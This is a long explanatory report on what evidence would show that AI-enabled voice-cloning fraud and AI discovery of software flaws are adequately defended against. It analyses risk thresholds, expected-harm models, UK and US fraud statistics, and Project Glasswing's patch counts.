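# What evidence would show that a dangerous AI capability is adequately defended against

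## What it means for a capability to be defended against

Companies that build the most advanced AI models offer some of them only to customers whose identity they have checked, and other models refuse whole classes of request. Developers usually tie such limits to a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which extra safeguards or limits on access begin to apply. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, for instance, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". When OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 at that level in April 2026, it added safeguards to the model and started a trusted-access programme (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

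The capability thresholds that trigger restrictions on AI developers become outdated. An ability that only one company could offer becomes cheap, rivals sell it, and the people it threatens change their habits and equipment. Someone may then propose raising the threshold, so that developers can freely offer a level of ability that was previously restricted. The proposal often rests on a claim that society can now cope, and testing that claim requires defining "cope" in measurable terms.

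In voice-cloning fraud, a caller uses an AI model to imitate a victim's relative or boss and asks for an urgent payment. A company that hosts a voice model on its own servers can watermark every recording. The developer of an open-weight model can't ensure this, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run them, and the developer can't withdraw them. Users can run such a model without the watermark or strip out a label built into it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

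The other capability is finding flaws in software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at this, but did not release it to the public. It gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could get ahead before other developers matched the model, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The research organisation Epoch AI separates two skills in Anthropic's claims for the model: finding a weakness, and developing an exploit, the working attack that uses it. The distinction matters for defence because a maintainer who finds a flaw with the same model can repair it. A bank faced with a cloned voice has no flaw to repair, so it has to defend itself by other means, such as calling the customer back on a known number.

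### Deriving a threshold from a limit on risk

Most thresholds in company policies describe what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts these with risk thresholds, which set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries already use such limits. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For each plant, the UK nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

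Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a risk limit. The decision-maker first sets the limit. Analysts then build risk models, which trace the paths from an AI model's abilities to a harm. On one such path, an AI model explains how to culture a pathogen, and a group acquires the pathogen and releases it, killing people. The analysts then find the level of ability at which the estimated risk on those paths would exceed the limit, and that level becomes the threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies let these estimates inform the threshold but not dictate it, because estimates of AI risk are still poor and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

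The paper notes that companies seemed to ask whether an ability *could* cause large-scale harm and to pay less attention to how likely that was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may strengthen its defences. A threshold derived from a risk limit therefore contains an assumption about how strong defences were when it was set. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, draw the same conclusion for open-weight models, arguing that the same capability can be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society that receives it.

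The wording of a capability threshold affects how easily better defences can bring a model back under it. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so a model could fall back below it as defences improve, with no change to the text. OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do. Part of it mentions attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", so the bar can rise a little as ordinary security improves. But a model that can automate finding and exploiting important flaws meets the definition however quickly the world patches them. To account for better defences, someone would have to rewrite a threshold like this and justify the change.

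### Why a fixed capability does not stay rare

Restrictions on a dangerous capability need revisiting partly because the capability usually gets cheaper to reproduce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability. A frontier policy applies to the best model of the moment, whose training costs keep climbing, so regulators have only a few very large computing clusters to watch. A fixed capability is a constant level of ability, such as finding a certain class of software flaw, and the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years for a capability that needed a world-class cluster to need only a high-end gaming chip. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues,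 2024) gives the early example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Misuse risk mostly depends on a fixed level of capability, so a model that can help a novice attack a power grid stays dangerous after a better model appears. Toner concludes that a regime meant to keep such abilities out of circulation indefinitely would grow more invasive and less effective every year. She proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, and using it to strengthen defences. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and forecasters can lengthen it by recognising earlier which ability is coming. Toner partly accepts the argument that defenders will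 always have better models to use against attackers with older ones, but treats this as one of several uses of the buffer. She also warns that buffers may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Whether a buffer does any good depends on a race. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a policy that gives selected defenders a dangerous model before the public gets it. The defenders gain an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protection before capable adversaries obtain a substitute, by theft, copying or a rival's release, and also before the scheduled public release. If deployment and substitution each happen at a constant average rate, the probability of a head start is

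μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' deployment rate, λ the adversaries' rate of finding a substitute, and τ the length of the window. Commey's baseline has adversaries taking about 1.05 years on average, which is an assumption of the model and no measurement. Suppose that defenders also need a year on average and that the window lasts a year. The formula then gives a 44 percent chance of a head start. Keeping the window open for ever lifts the figure only to 51 percent, because the adversaries' own progress now sets the limit. Cutting the average deployment time to three months, with a one-year window, lifts it to 80 percent. On these assumptions, a longer restriction is a weak replacement for faster defence.

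### Expected harm and the test of adequate defence

Bernardi and colleagues define *adaptation* as reducing the expected negative impact of a given AI capability at a given level of spread. This excludes any gains from keeping the model away from people. They describe harm as arising in five stages: developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation acts on the last three. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier for the person attempting it, defence makes an attempt less likely to work, and remedy limits the damage after one has worked. In their example of a criminal who sends personalised phishing emails to steal company secrets, hiding staff contact details is avoidance, training staff to spot the emails is defence, and planting false documents on the company's servers is remedy.

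These interventions line up with the terms of a standard calculation:

**expected harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success**

The calculation covers a stated period, usually a year. Avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence lowers the chance of success and remedy lowers the loss. Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to each attack route separately and add up the results. The nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) split attempts further, into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks.

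A capability is *adequately defended against* when the expected harm from its use, after the restriction ends, stays below a stated tolerance. The tolerance is the largest expected harm that the decision-maker has said in advance it will accept. Setting it in advance matters because a company that has already built a product can nearly always find a reason why the estimated risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues list preventing such reasoning among the main benefits of risk thresholds, and consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them.

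The definition leaves several choices to the decision-maker, and each can change the verdict:

- **The form of release.** A model behind a company's own interface and a downloadable one expose the public to different attackers.
- **The period and the territory.** A twelve-month period suits fraud. It would miss a biological weapon that takes years to develop. A service sold worldwide can cause harm anywhere.
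- **The harm that counts.** Fraud existed long before voice cloning, so the tolerance has to cover either all impersonation fraud or the part that cloning adds.
- **The shape of the harm.** An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean ten thousand frauds of $1,000 each, or one chance in a thousand of a $10 billion blackout. Regulators who deal with fatal accidents commonly set a separate limit for each level of severity, and a capability with a catastrophic tail calls for the same treatment.

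Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to worldwide cyber harm, which they put at roughly $500 billion without AI. They compare this increase with a reference of $1 billion, taken from California's AI safety law, SB-53, where it applies to the damage from a single incident. They say their inputs are mostly illustrative guesses, so the totals deserve little trust, but the breakdown is more useful. About $50 billion of the increase comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, where they think defenders' own AI tools are most mature. Even if those defences worked perfectly, about $18 billion would remain from more skilled intrusions. On these guesses, an excellent defence against one route of attack would still leave the capability as a whole far from adequately defended against.

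People who argue for raising a threshold usually cite four kinds of measurement, called indicators, as evidence about the terms of the formula.

| Evidence | What it informs | Voice-cloning fraud | AI discovery of software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses | The product of all three factors | Money that victims report sending to callers with cloned voices | Ransoms and thefts after break-ins |
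| Patches and other deployed defences | Chance of success | Share of banks that call back on a known number before a large transfer | Share of affected systems that run the fix |
| Incident records | Attempts × chance of success, or attempts alone where the record includes failures | Cases logged by police and banks | Recorded break-ins through newly found flaws |
| Attack tests on hardened targets | Chance of success | Test calls to staff who follow the call-back rule | Trial intrusions into systems whose owners have installed the recommended defences |

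The number of attempts is the hardest to measure, because records seldom include failed attacks and nobody can record the attacks that would have happened if the tool had been easier to get. The loss from each successful attack is known only when the victim estimates it.

### Three different grounds for raising a threshold

People who argue that a restriction is no longer needed may mean that defences have improved, that the capability is available elsewhere, or that the original danger was overestimated. They often don't distinguish these claims, and a year without major incidents is consistent with any of them.

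*Better defences* means that an attack's chance of success, the loss it causes, or attackers' willingness to try has fallen for reasons other than the restriction. This is the only one of the three that is a claim about defence, and the only one we can confirm using the definition above. It also depends on the defences staying in place, so if banks drop their call-back rules to save customers time, the case for the higher threshold lapses.

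*Availability elsewhere* means that attackers can already get the same ability from another source, so a release carries little marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. OpenAI's framework takes rivals' behaviour into account in this way. The argument can be sound even when the capability remains undefended. If free tools already clone voices well, one company's restriction prevents little fraud, and total losses may still be far above any level a government would say it tolerates.

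The comparison also needs a baseline, and Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which one. It could be a world without AI, a world with competitors' current systems, or a world that also includes the systems competitors are about to release. Including expected releases encourages each company to be reckless on the grounds that the others will be. Tse and colleagues warn that small additions also accumulate. Ten successive releases that each raise the harm by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent, even though each looked minor when its developer assessed it.

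Commey points out that whether a capability is "already available" depends on who wants it. A state agency or an organised criminal group may steal a model, copy it through its public interface or buy access through a middleman, but an opportunist usually can't. In Commey's model, a public release adds little to what well-equipped adversaries would soon have anyway, but gives opportunists nearly the whole benefit. The same reasoning applies to defenders without money or contacts, so a restriction can hold back a small hospital's security staff for longer than the gang that targets the hospital. Commey says this doesn't settle whether to release a model, because enough opportunists can outweigh the gain to defenders.

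A danger has been *overestimated* if the original estimate was too high or the threshold's wording covered models it was never meant to cover. Anthropic described something close to this in April 2026, when it wrote that its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, read literally, would already apply to many existing models. It said this reading did not match the risks the policy was about and that it would probably revise the wording. Such a revision may be right, but it needs evidence about what models can do for an attacker, which figures on vaccine stocks or patching don't provide.

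A government may be right to lift a restriction on a tool because attackers already have it from another source. But if the government mistakenly believes the reason is that defences have improved, it may stop paying for them.

### Harm under restriction and harm after it

Even if careful records clearly show that defences have improved, those records come from a period when the restriction was in force. The decision depends on the harm that would follow once the restriction is lifted.

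Suppose only vetted customers can use a model that finds software flaws, but criminals who get hold of it attempt 1,000 attacks a year. If 2 percent succeed and each success costs $50,000, the expected harm is $1 million a year. Companies then patch faster, which halves the success rate and cuts the harm to $500,000. If the developer now opens the model to everyone and attempts rise tenfold, the harm becomes $5 million, even with the faster patching. The patching did help, but nobody could have predicted this rise from the falling losses alone.

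Wider access is unlikely to change only the number of attempts. New attackers may be less skilled than the few who got around the restriction, which would lower the average chance of success. They may also have more time to practise against the defences, which would raise it. If the weights are downloadable, attackers can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Defenders gain access too, and a maintainer who could never have joined a programme like Glasswing may fix flaws that would otherwise have stayed open. Anterola and colleagues leave this benefit out of their model but say a parallel estimate of it is needed. Wider access to voice cloning helps defenders much less.

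One way to forecast harm under public access is to scale up the harm observed under vetted access. Anterola and colleagues give each form of release a number for its harm relative to open access through a company's public interface. Public access counts as 1, vetted access as some fraction of that, and downloadable weights can exceed 1. Dividing the harm observed under vetted access by its fraction gives the forecast, which is therefore sensitive to errors in the fraction. On the paper's central guesses, a vetting scheme would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level to keep added cyber harm under $1 billion a year. If a scheme achieved that, observed harm would need multiplying by about 67 to predict harm under public access, but if the true figure were 5 percent, the right multiplier would be 20. The researchers chose these fractions using their own judgement and cite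 no measurements for them. Measuring them would take audits of how often vetting admits the wrong customer, how often users defeat the model's refusals, and how often accounts fall into other hands.

The other way is to lift the restriction in steps and watch the results. Tse and colleagues describe how the developer of the model GLM-5.3 let vetted security partners test it first, then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights last. Each step produces data from conditions a little closer to the final ones. The developer can restore the limits if losses climb while the model is still on its servers, but not after it publishes the weights. The estimate made just before publication therefore has to cover attackers who did not appear in any earlier step, including people who will alter the model in ways the hosted service did not allow.

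## What fraud losses can and cannot show

If defences against cloned voices are working, bank customers and staff should lose less money to voice-cloning fraud. Anyone who proposes lifting restrictions on a voice model is therefore likely to start with fraud statistics. Money lost is the closest of the four indicators to expected harm. But the published totals cover every kind of fraud, and each total depends on who reports losses and who counts them.

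### How the main totals are made

The most quoted American figures on fraud losses come from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center by people who believe they are victims of online crime. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Reported losses reached $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than the year before, according to AARP (2026), an association for older Americans. This total depends on the amounts that complainants say they lost. Someone caught in a fake investment might report the sum they paid in, or the larger balance that the fraudster's website displayed.

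The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, runs a database called Consumer Sentinel that takes in reports from nearly 180 data sources, including other government agencies and companies (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). Reported losses have quintupled since 2020 (PYMNTS, *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*). The number of fraud reports rose from 2.6 million in 2024 to roughly 3 million in 2025 (Crowdfund Insider, *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year*, 2026). Part of that growth may come from wider data collection, since the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) lists 32 new member agencies and 70 new data sources in 2025. Victims can also complain to both the FBI and the FTC, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

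In 2024 the number of fraud reports to the FTC was stable, but reported losses rose 25 percent to $12.5 billion. The FTC attributed the rise to an increase in the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money, from 27 to 38 percent. Scams may have become more convincing, or people who spotted a scam in time may have stopped reporting it. We can't tell which from the reports alone, because they leave out people who were approached and told nobody.

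Britain's main fraud-loss series comes from banks' records. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade body, describes how member firms fill in an agreed template and analysts then check the arithmetic, compare each firm's numbers with its earlier ones and query anything implausible. Each defrauded card or account counts as one case, but only if money was lost. Losses are gross, so they include money that a bank later recovers. The report separates *unauthorised* fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, from *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, in which the criminal tricks the account holder into making it. Most voice-cloning fraud would be APP fraud.

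| UK Finance, losses in £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 783.8 | 730.4 | 726.9 | 708.7 | 744.2 | 703.4 |
| Authorised (APP) | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |
| Total | 1,204.6 | 1,313.6 | 1,212.1 | 1,168.4 | 1,228.2 | 1,279.8 |

Total UK fraud losses have stayed within about 12 percent of their 2023 low for six years. According to The Paypers' *UK Finance*, they were £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, up 8 percent on a year earlier, as authorised push payment (APP) losses rose 22 percent and unauthorised losses fell 2 percent.

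Even bank records change after publication. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reported UK Finance's original figures for 2024, which showed a 20 percent fall in APP cases. UK Finance credited better detection technology and more wary customers. Its 2026 report gives 232,427 cases for 2023 and 231,474 for 2024, a fall of only 0.4 percent. UK Finance warns that it restates its series when it corrects errors or receives more information. Anyone who had cited the 20 percent fall as proof of better defence would have lost that evidence within about a year.

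The Crime Survey for England and Wales avoids the problem of who chooses to report, because interviewers ask a sample of people aged 16 and over, face to face, about crimes they experienced in the past year, including those they never took to the police. ONS, the UK's statistics office, uses the survey to estimate that there were 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to June 2026, up 11 percent on the year before and 34 percent since 2017. In the same twelve months, the number of fraud reports that UK Finance passed to the national reporting service rose by 79 percent, mainly because member firms took more part in the scheme. The survey is the better guide to the trend, but it covers only people in private households, so it would miss a case where a finance clerk pays out company money after a call that clones the boss's voice.

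### Counting the fraud that used AI

The FBI's 2025 report was the first in its series to count complaints mentioning AI separately. The FBI received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. They made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all reported losses.

The count therefore depends on what the victim wrote. A father who wired money after hearing a perfect copy of his daughter's voice may never suspect a machine, in which case his complaint won't mention one. *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, from iTnews, reports that the FBI said its figures could be understated. Some could also be too high. Someone who put savings into a fake "AI trading" fund might well mention AI, though the fraudster may have used none. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893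 million, so this could be a large error. iTnews calls that $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but a reference to AI in a complaint doesn't confirm that the fraudster used it.

UK Finance's tables have no AI category, although LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* (2026) reports that its officials say AI lowers the barrier to entry for criminals. Banks would struggle to provide figures for such a category. They ask victims of authorised push payment fraud where the scam began, but in 2025 they could not establish this for 24 percent of the money lost, up from 4 percent in 2022. If a bank doesn't know whether a scam started with a phone call, it is unlikely to know whether the caller's voice was synthetic.

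A cruder approach is to look at the scams that a cloned voice would help most. UK losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. Losses to "CEO fraud", in which someone impersonates a senior manager to get an urgent payment, fell by 53 percent in 2025, to £5.6 million. These falls are probably the most encouraging evidence in the British data that banks can cope with voice cloning, but they are indirect evidence because UK Finance classes scams by the criminal's story and not by the tools used. Cloned voices may also help with romance scams, where losses rose by 23 percent. The CEO fraud figure covers only 197 cases, so a single £5 million theft would have nearly doubled it.

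### Estimating the losses that nobody reports

Reported fraud losses are only a fraction of the true losses, as an FTC official told Congress in March 2026. In a 2024 report on older consumers, the FTC estimated that total fraud losses in 2023 were between roughly $24 billion and $158 billion, while people had reported about $10 billion. It scaled up the reported losses using a survey of how often fraud victims complain. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows whether people who lose very large sums report them more often than people who lose less. If they do, few large losses are missing and the true total is near the bottom of the range. Because the top of the range is more than six times the bottom, the estimate is of little use for detecting a 20 or 30 percent change in harm.

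The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) starts from the FBI's complaints instead. It puts the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $80.7 billion involving cryptocurrency and $6.3 billion of AI-enabled fraud. Each estimate is about 7.1 times the matching FBI figure, so the group seems to have applied a single multiplier throughout. That assumes people deceived by AI report fraud as often as other victims, which is doubtful if many of them don't know AI was involved. A fixed multiplier also adds no information about the trend. The group's estimate rose by 25.8 percent in a year because the FBI's total rose by 26 percent, and it would have risen just as much if fraud had been constant and victims had become more willing to report it.

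Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, concluded in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that surveys asking people how much they lost to online crime tend to err upwards and that their totals deserve very little trust. Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so the national total depends on a handful of answers. In a survey of 1,000 people that represents 200 million adults, each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one respondent who claims a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the estimate. If that claim is exaggerated, nothing offsets it, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

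A single respondent can distort the Crime Survey's headline figure much less, because it counts incidents and one person can add only a few. That figure doesn't measure how much money was lost, but the survey does record how many frauds cost the victim money. Of the 4.2 million incidents that ONS estimated for the year to March 2025, about 3 million involved a loss, and the victim got all the money back in 2.1 million of those.

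### Why a flat total can hide a growing attack

Even perfect figures, with every loss reported and correctly valued, would be hard to use. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 1% | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Year 2 | 2 million | 0.5% | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Year 3, after the restriction ends | 4 million | 0.5% | $1,000 | $20 million |

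Between the first and second years, fraud attempts doubled and the banks halved the share that succeeded, so losses stayed at $10 million. An official who had set a tolerance of $12 million might conclude from those two years that the threat was stable. If lifting the restriction then doubled attempts again, losses would double to $20 million. To hold losses at $10 million, the banks would have to halve the success rate again, to 0.25 percent, and the flat total does not show whether they could.

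Something like the second year may have happened in Britain. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, counted 62 percent more scam attempts at nine UK institutions in 2025, according to a foreword it co-wrote for the UK Finance report. UK Finance recorded only 7 percent more successful APP cases. If both figures described the same banks, the share of attempts that succeeded would have fallen by about a third. However, UK Finance collects data from more than thirty firms, and software that gets better at recognising scams will count more of them even when criminals make no more attempts.

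### Rates and comparisons

Dividing losses by attempts would separate the two trends. The nearest published figure is UK Finance's estimate that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted, where the amount attempted is the sum of what was stopped and what was lost. The estimate covers only unauthorised fraud, so it excludes scams that use a cloned voice to persuade the account holder to pay. UK Finance also doesn't explain how firms value a payment that never went through, or how they exclude genuine payments blocked by mistake. The stopped amount for cheques fell from £550.8 million in 2019 to £33.1 million in 2021. Swings like that probably reflect the sums criminals wrote on forged cheques more than how well banks detected them.

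The amount of fraud that banks stop is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of attempted fraud it represents. Banks reported stopping £870 million in the first half of 2025, according to UK Finance (2025), and £810.5 million in the first half of 2026. The drop could mean that detection got worse or that criminals made fewer attempts. Fewer attempts is the more likely explanation, because losses also fell slightly and the share stopped was again about 70 percent.

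Losses as a share of spending are easier to calculate, because banks know how much their customers spend. Losses on UK cards fell by only 4 percent between 2016 and 2025, from £618.1 million to £594.9 million, but as a share of card spending they fell by about a third, from 0.084 percent to 0.057 percent. The average loss per case also fell, from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, which UK Finance credits to one-time passcodes and similar checks. Meanwhile the number of cases doubled. Card defences therefore seem to have made thefts smaller on average but not rarer, which the total alone does not show.

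UK Finance's figures for telephone banking show why fraud losses should be measured against usage. Losses there more than halved in 2025, to £7.9 million. UK Finance says that software which recognises a customer's voice is still an effective defence, which suggests that cloned voices are not defeating it. But it also says that fewer people now bank by phone, which could explain some of the fall. To test this defence, a regulator would need losses per call and, ideally, the number of calls in which the software rejected a synthetic voice.

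Comparing fraud rates within the same period removes the effect of any change that affects everyone. Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments that customers start through third-party services, found lower fraud rates when customers approved payments in a banking app than in a browser. But app users may differ from browser users, such as by being younger or making smaller payments. A stronger design compares banks that adopt one defence at different times. For example, ten banks might start in January to call customers back before large transfers, and ten similar banks might start in July. All twenty would face the same criminals and the same AI tools. If fraud per thousand transfers fell at the first ten in spring and at the other ten only after July, it would be hard to explain the pattern without the call-backs. Researchers could compare countries in the same way, but they would need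 to adjust for differences in national reporting rules.

Such a study needs data on individual firms, whose fraud rates can differ enormously. In Britain in the first half of 2024, smaller firms received fraudulent payments at 41 times the rate, by value, of the 14 largest banking groups, according to Plenitude Consulting. The study also needs firms to adopt the defence at different times, but regulators usually prefer a single start date.

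### The British reimbursement rule

In October 2024 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made banks repay most victims of APP fraud, replacing a voluntary code. The bank that sends the payment and the one that receives it now share the cost (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The rule covers payments between UK accounts by individuals, very small businesses and charities. Victims must claim within 13 months and can be repaid up to £85,000.

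The rule gave banks a strong reason to stop scams. It also gave victims a reason to report small losses they might once have written off, and dishonest customers a reason to invent some. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) calls invented claims first-party fraud. Better defence lowers the number of claims, while the new incentives to claim raise it, so the number alone can't measure the defence. In October 2025 the PSR nevertheless said that lower claim volumes over the first nine months showed that firms were "stopping fraud". In July 2026, PSR (2026) described an initial increase in claims over the first 13 months, followed by a steady level. The two statements may use different baselines, but either way, lower claim volumes alone were not enough to show that firms were stopping fraud.

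Frontier Economics, a consultancy, published an independent evaluation of the UK's reimbursement rule on 1 July 2026. It found that losses had fallen by £73 million a year and that there were about 35,000 fewer scams, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). The firms with the most fraud beforehand had improved the most. We would expect this if the rule worked, since those firms had the most to lose, but firms with an unusually bad year also tend to move back towards the average anyway. Frontier Economics concluded that the rule was a significant driver of firms' action but not the only one. Victims also got back 65 percent of what they lost, up from 54 percent, which moved losses from customers to banks but did not recover the money from criminals.

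UK Finance's figures for the same period instead show a rise in APP losses, of 19 percent in 2025. The PSR gives two reasons for the discrepancy. Frontier dated each fraud by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. UK Finance also counts payments outside the rule, such as those from businesses and those sent abroad.

The difference in coverage explains only a small part of the gap. APP losses rose by £92.4 million in 2025, and £76.7 million of that came from ordinary domestic transfers through the Faster Payments system, the main type of payment the rule covers. Payments sent abroad account for about £20 million, and losses from business accounts fell. The difference in dates is a more likely explanation. Investment and romance scams can run for years before victims realise, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the rule existed.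 The payment date is the right one for judging a defence, because only payments made after October 2024 were subject to the new checks. But figures based on payment date leave out recent scams that victims haven't yet noticed, which makes the latest months look better than they are.

### Displacement to weaker targets

Criminals who find one target harder may give up or move to another. UK Finance says that stronger authentication and detection are pushing criminals from technical fraud towards scams that persuade victims to pay. That would fit the fall in unauthorised losses and the rise in APP losses. UK Finance also reports that criminals typically use counterfeit copies of British cards in countries that have not yet adopted chip and PIN. In both cases, the defence works where it is installed, but some of the harm moves elsewhere.

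Displacement can make comparisons between early and late adopters badly misleading. Suppose two banks each lose £10 million a year. The first introduces call-backs and its losses fall to £4 million, but some of the criminals move to the second, where losses rise to £14 million. A researcher who uses the second bank to estimate what the first would have lost without call-backs would conclude that call-backs saved £10 million. But the two banks' combined losses fell only from £20 million to £18 million, a saving of £2 million. If every bank then adopts call-backs, the criminals have fewer places to go, and the saving might be larger or smaller than £2 million, depending on what they try next. A good study therefore also counts losses where the criminals are likely to go, such as banks without the defence, other payment methods and other countries.

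There is some sign that the reimbursement rule pushed fraud towards payments it doesn't cover. APP payments sent abroad, which fall outside the rule, cost victims £25.9 million in 2023 and £69.6 million in 2025. That rise of nearly £44 million equals 60 percent of the annual saving that Frontier Economics found. It would be wrong to blame all of it on the rule, because more than half of the rise came in 2024, when the rule was in force for less than three months. In *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, Frontier judges that the fall in fraud probably outweighed both the cost to banks and any shift to channels outside the rule.

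The shift of fraud abroad is the harder problem for a decision about a voice model. British losses to cloned voices could fall to almost nothing, which would seem to support a higher threshold, while fraudsters used the same model to call people in countries where banks don't make these checks.

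## Patches and other defences: from a fix that exists to a fix that is installed

Counts of deployed defences are a narrower measure than fraud totals. They indicate how likely an attack is to succeed, and they can show a change before anyone loses money. Software flaws have the best records, because each flaw has a specific repair that goes through the same stages. Someone finds the flaw, someone confirms that it is real, and the finder reports it to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software. The maintainer acknowledges the report and publishes a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. A patch protects a computer only once it is installed there, and most published figures don't cover installation.

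### Project Glasswing, stage by stage

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners search their own systems with Claude Mythos Preview, while Anthropic runs its models over open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work on a dashboard. These are the figures for 2 November 2026, covering flaws of every severity.

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
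|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a model (candidates) | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched upstream, meaning by the maintainer | 629 | 1.7% |
| Installed by users | not counted | – |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produces, before a person has looked at it. Anthropic sends some candidates to six outside firms, which try to reproduce each one. Of the 5,087 reported findings, 1,862 had been through this check. The other 3,225 may include false alarms because Anthropic sent them straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings.

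Maintainers had patched 12.4 percent of the findings that Anthropic reported to them and 1.7 percent of the candidates. The 12.4 percent is the fairer measure of the maintainers' performance, since they can't repair flaws they haven't heard of. But unreported flaws also matter to a decision about releasing the model, because an attacker with the same model could find them. The 1.7 percent takes those flaws into account, but most candidates are unchecked. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones, so a smaller share of the rest may be real.

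### Why one count has 629 fixes and another 217

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked the programme since April. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he reports 217 fixed flaws as of the same date, about a third of Anthropic's number.

Both numbers come from Anthropic's website. The 629 is a headline total, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings where a patch landed after Anthropic sent its report. The 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list in which each finding appears as a coded fingerprint until Anthropic publishes the details.

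The ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419, which leaves 5,276. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, splits these into 4,866 that maintainers have received, 193 that Anthropic has yet to report, and the 217 fixes. Adding the 4,866 to the 217 gives 5,083 reported flaws, four fewer than the 5,087 on the dashboard. The larger discrepancy is in the number of patches. Anthropic's headline total includes roughly 412 flaws that the ledger apparently still lists as only reported.

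Anthropic doesn't define "fixed", so any explanation is a guess. Under the policy in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Perhaps an entry becomes "fixed" only when that period ends.

Garrity's earlier posts allow a check on this. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that the ledger showed 27 fixes in June, when the dashboard's latest total was 97. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 202 fixes on the ledger and 421 on the dashboard by early September. If the 45-day wait fully explained the gap, nearly all of those 421 should have appeared on the ledger as fixed by 2 November, but it had gained only 15. Slow bookkeeping is the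 likelier reason, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches.

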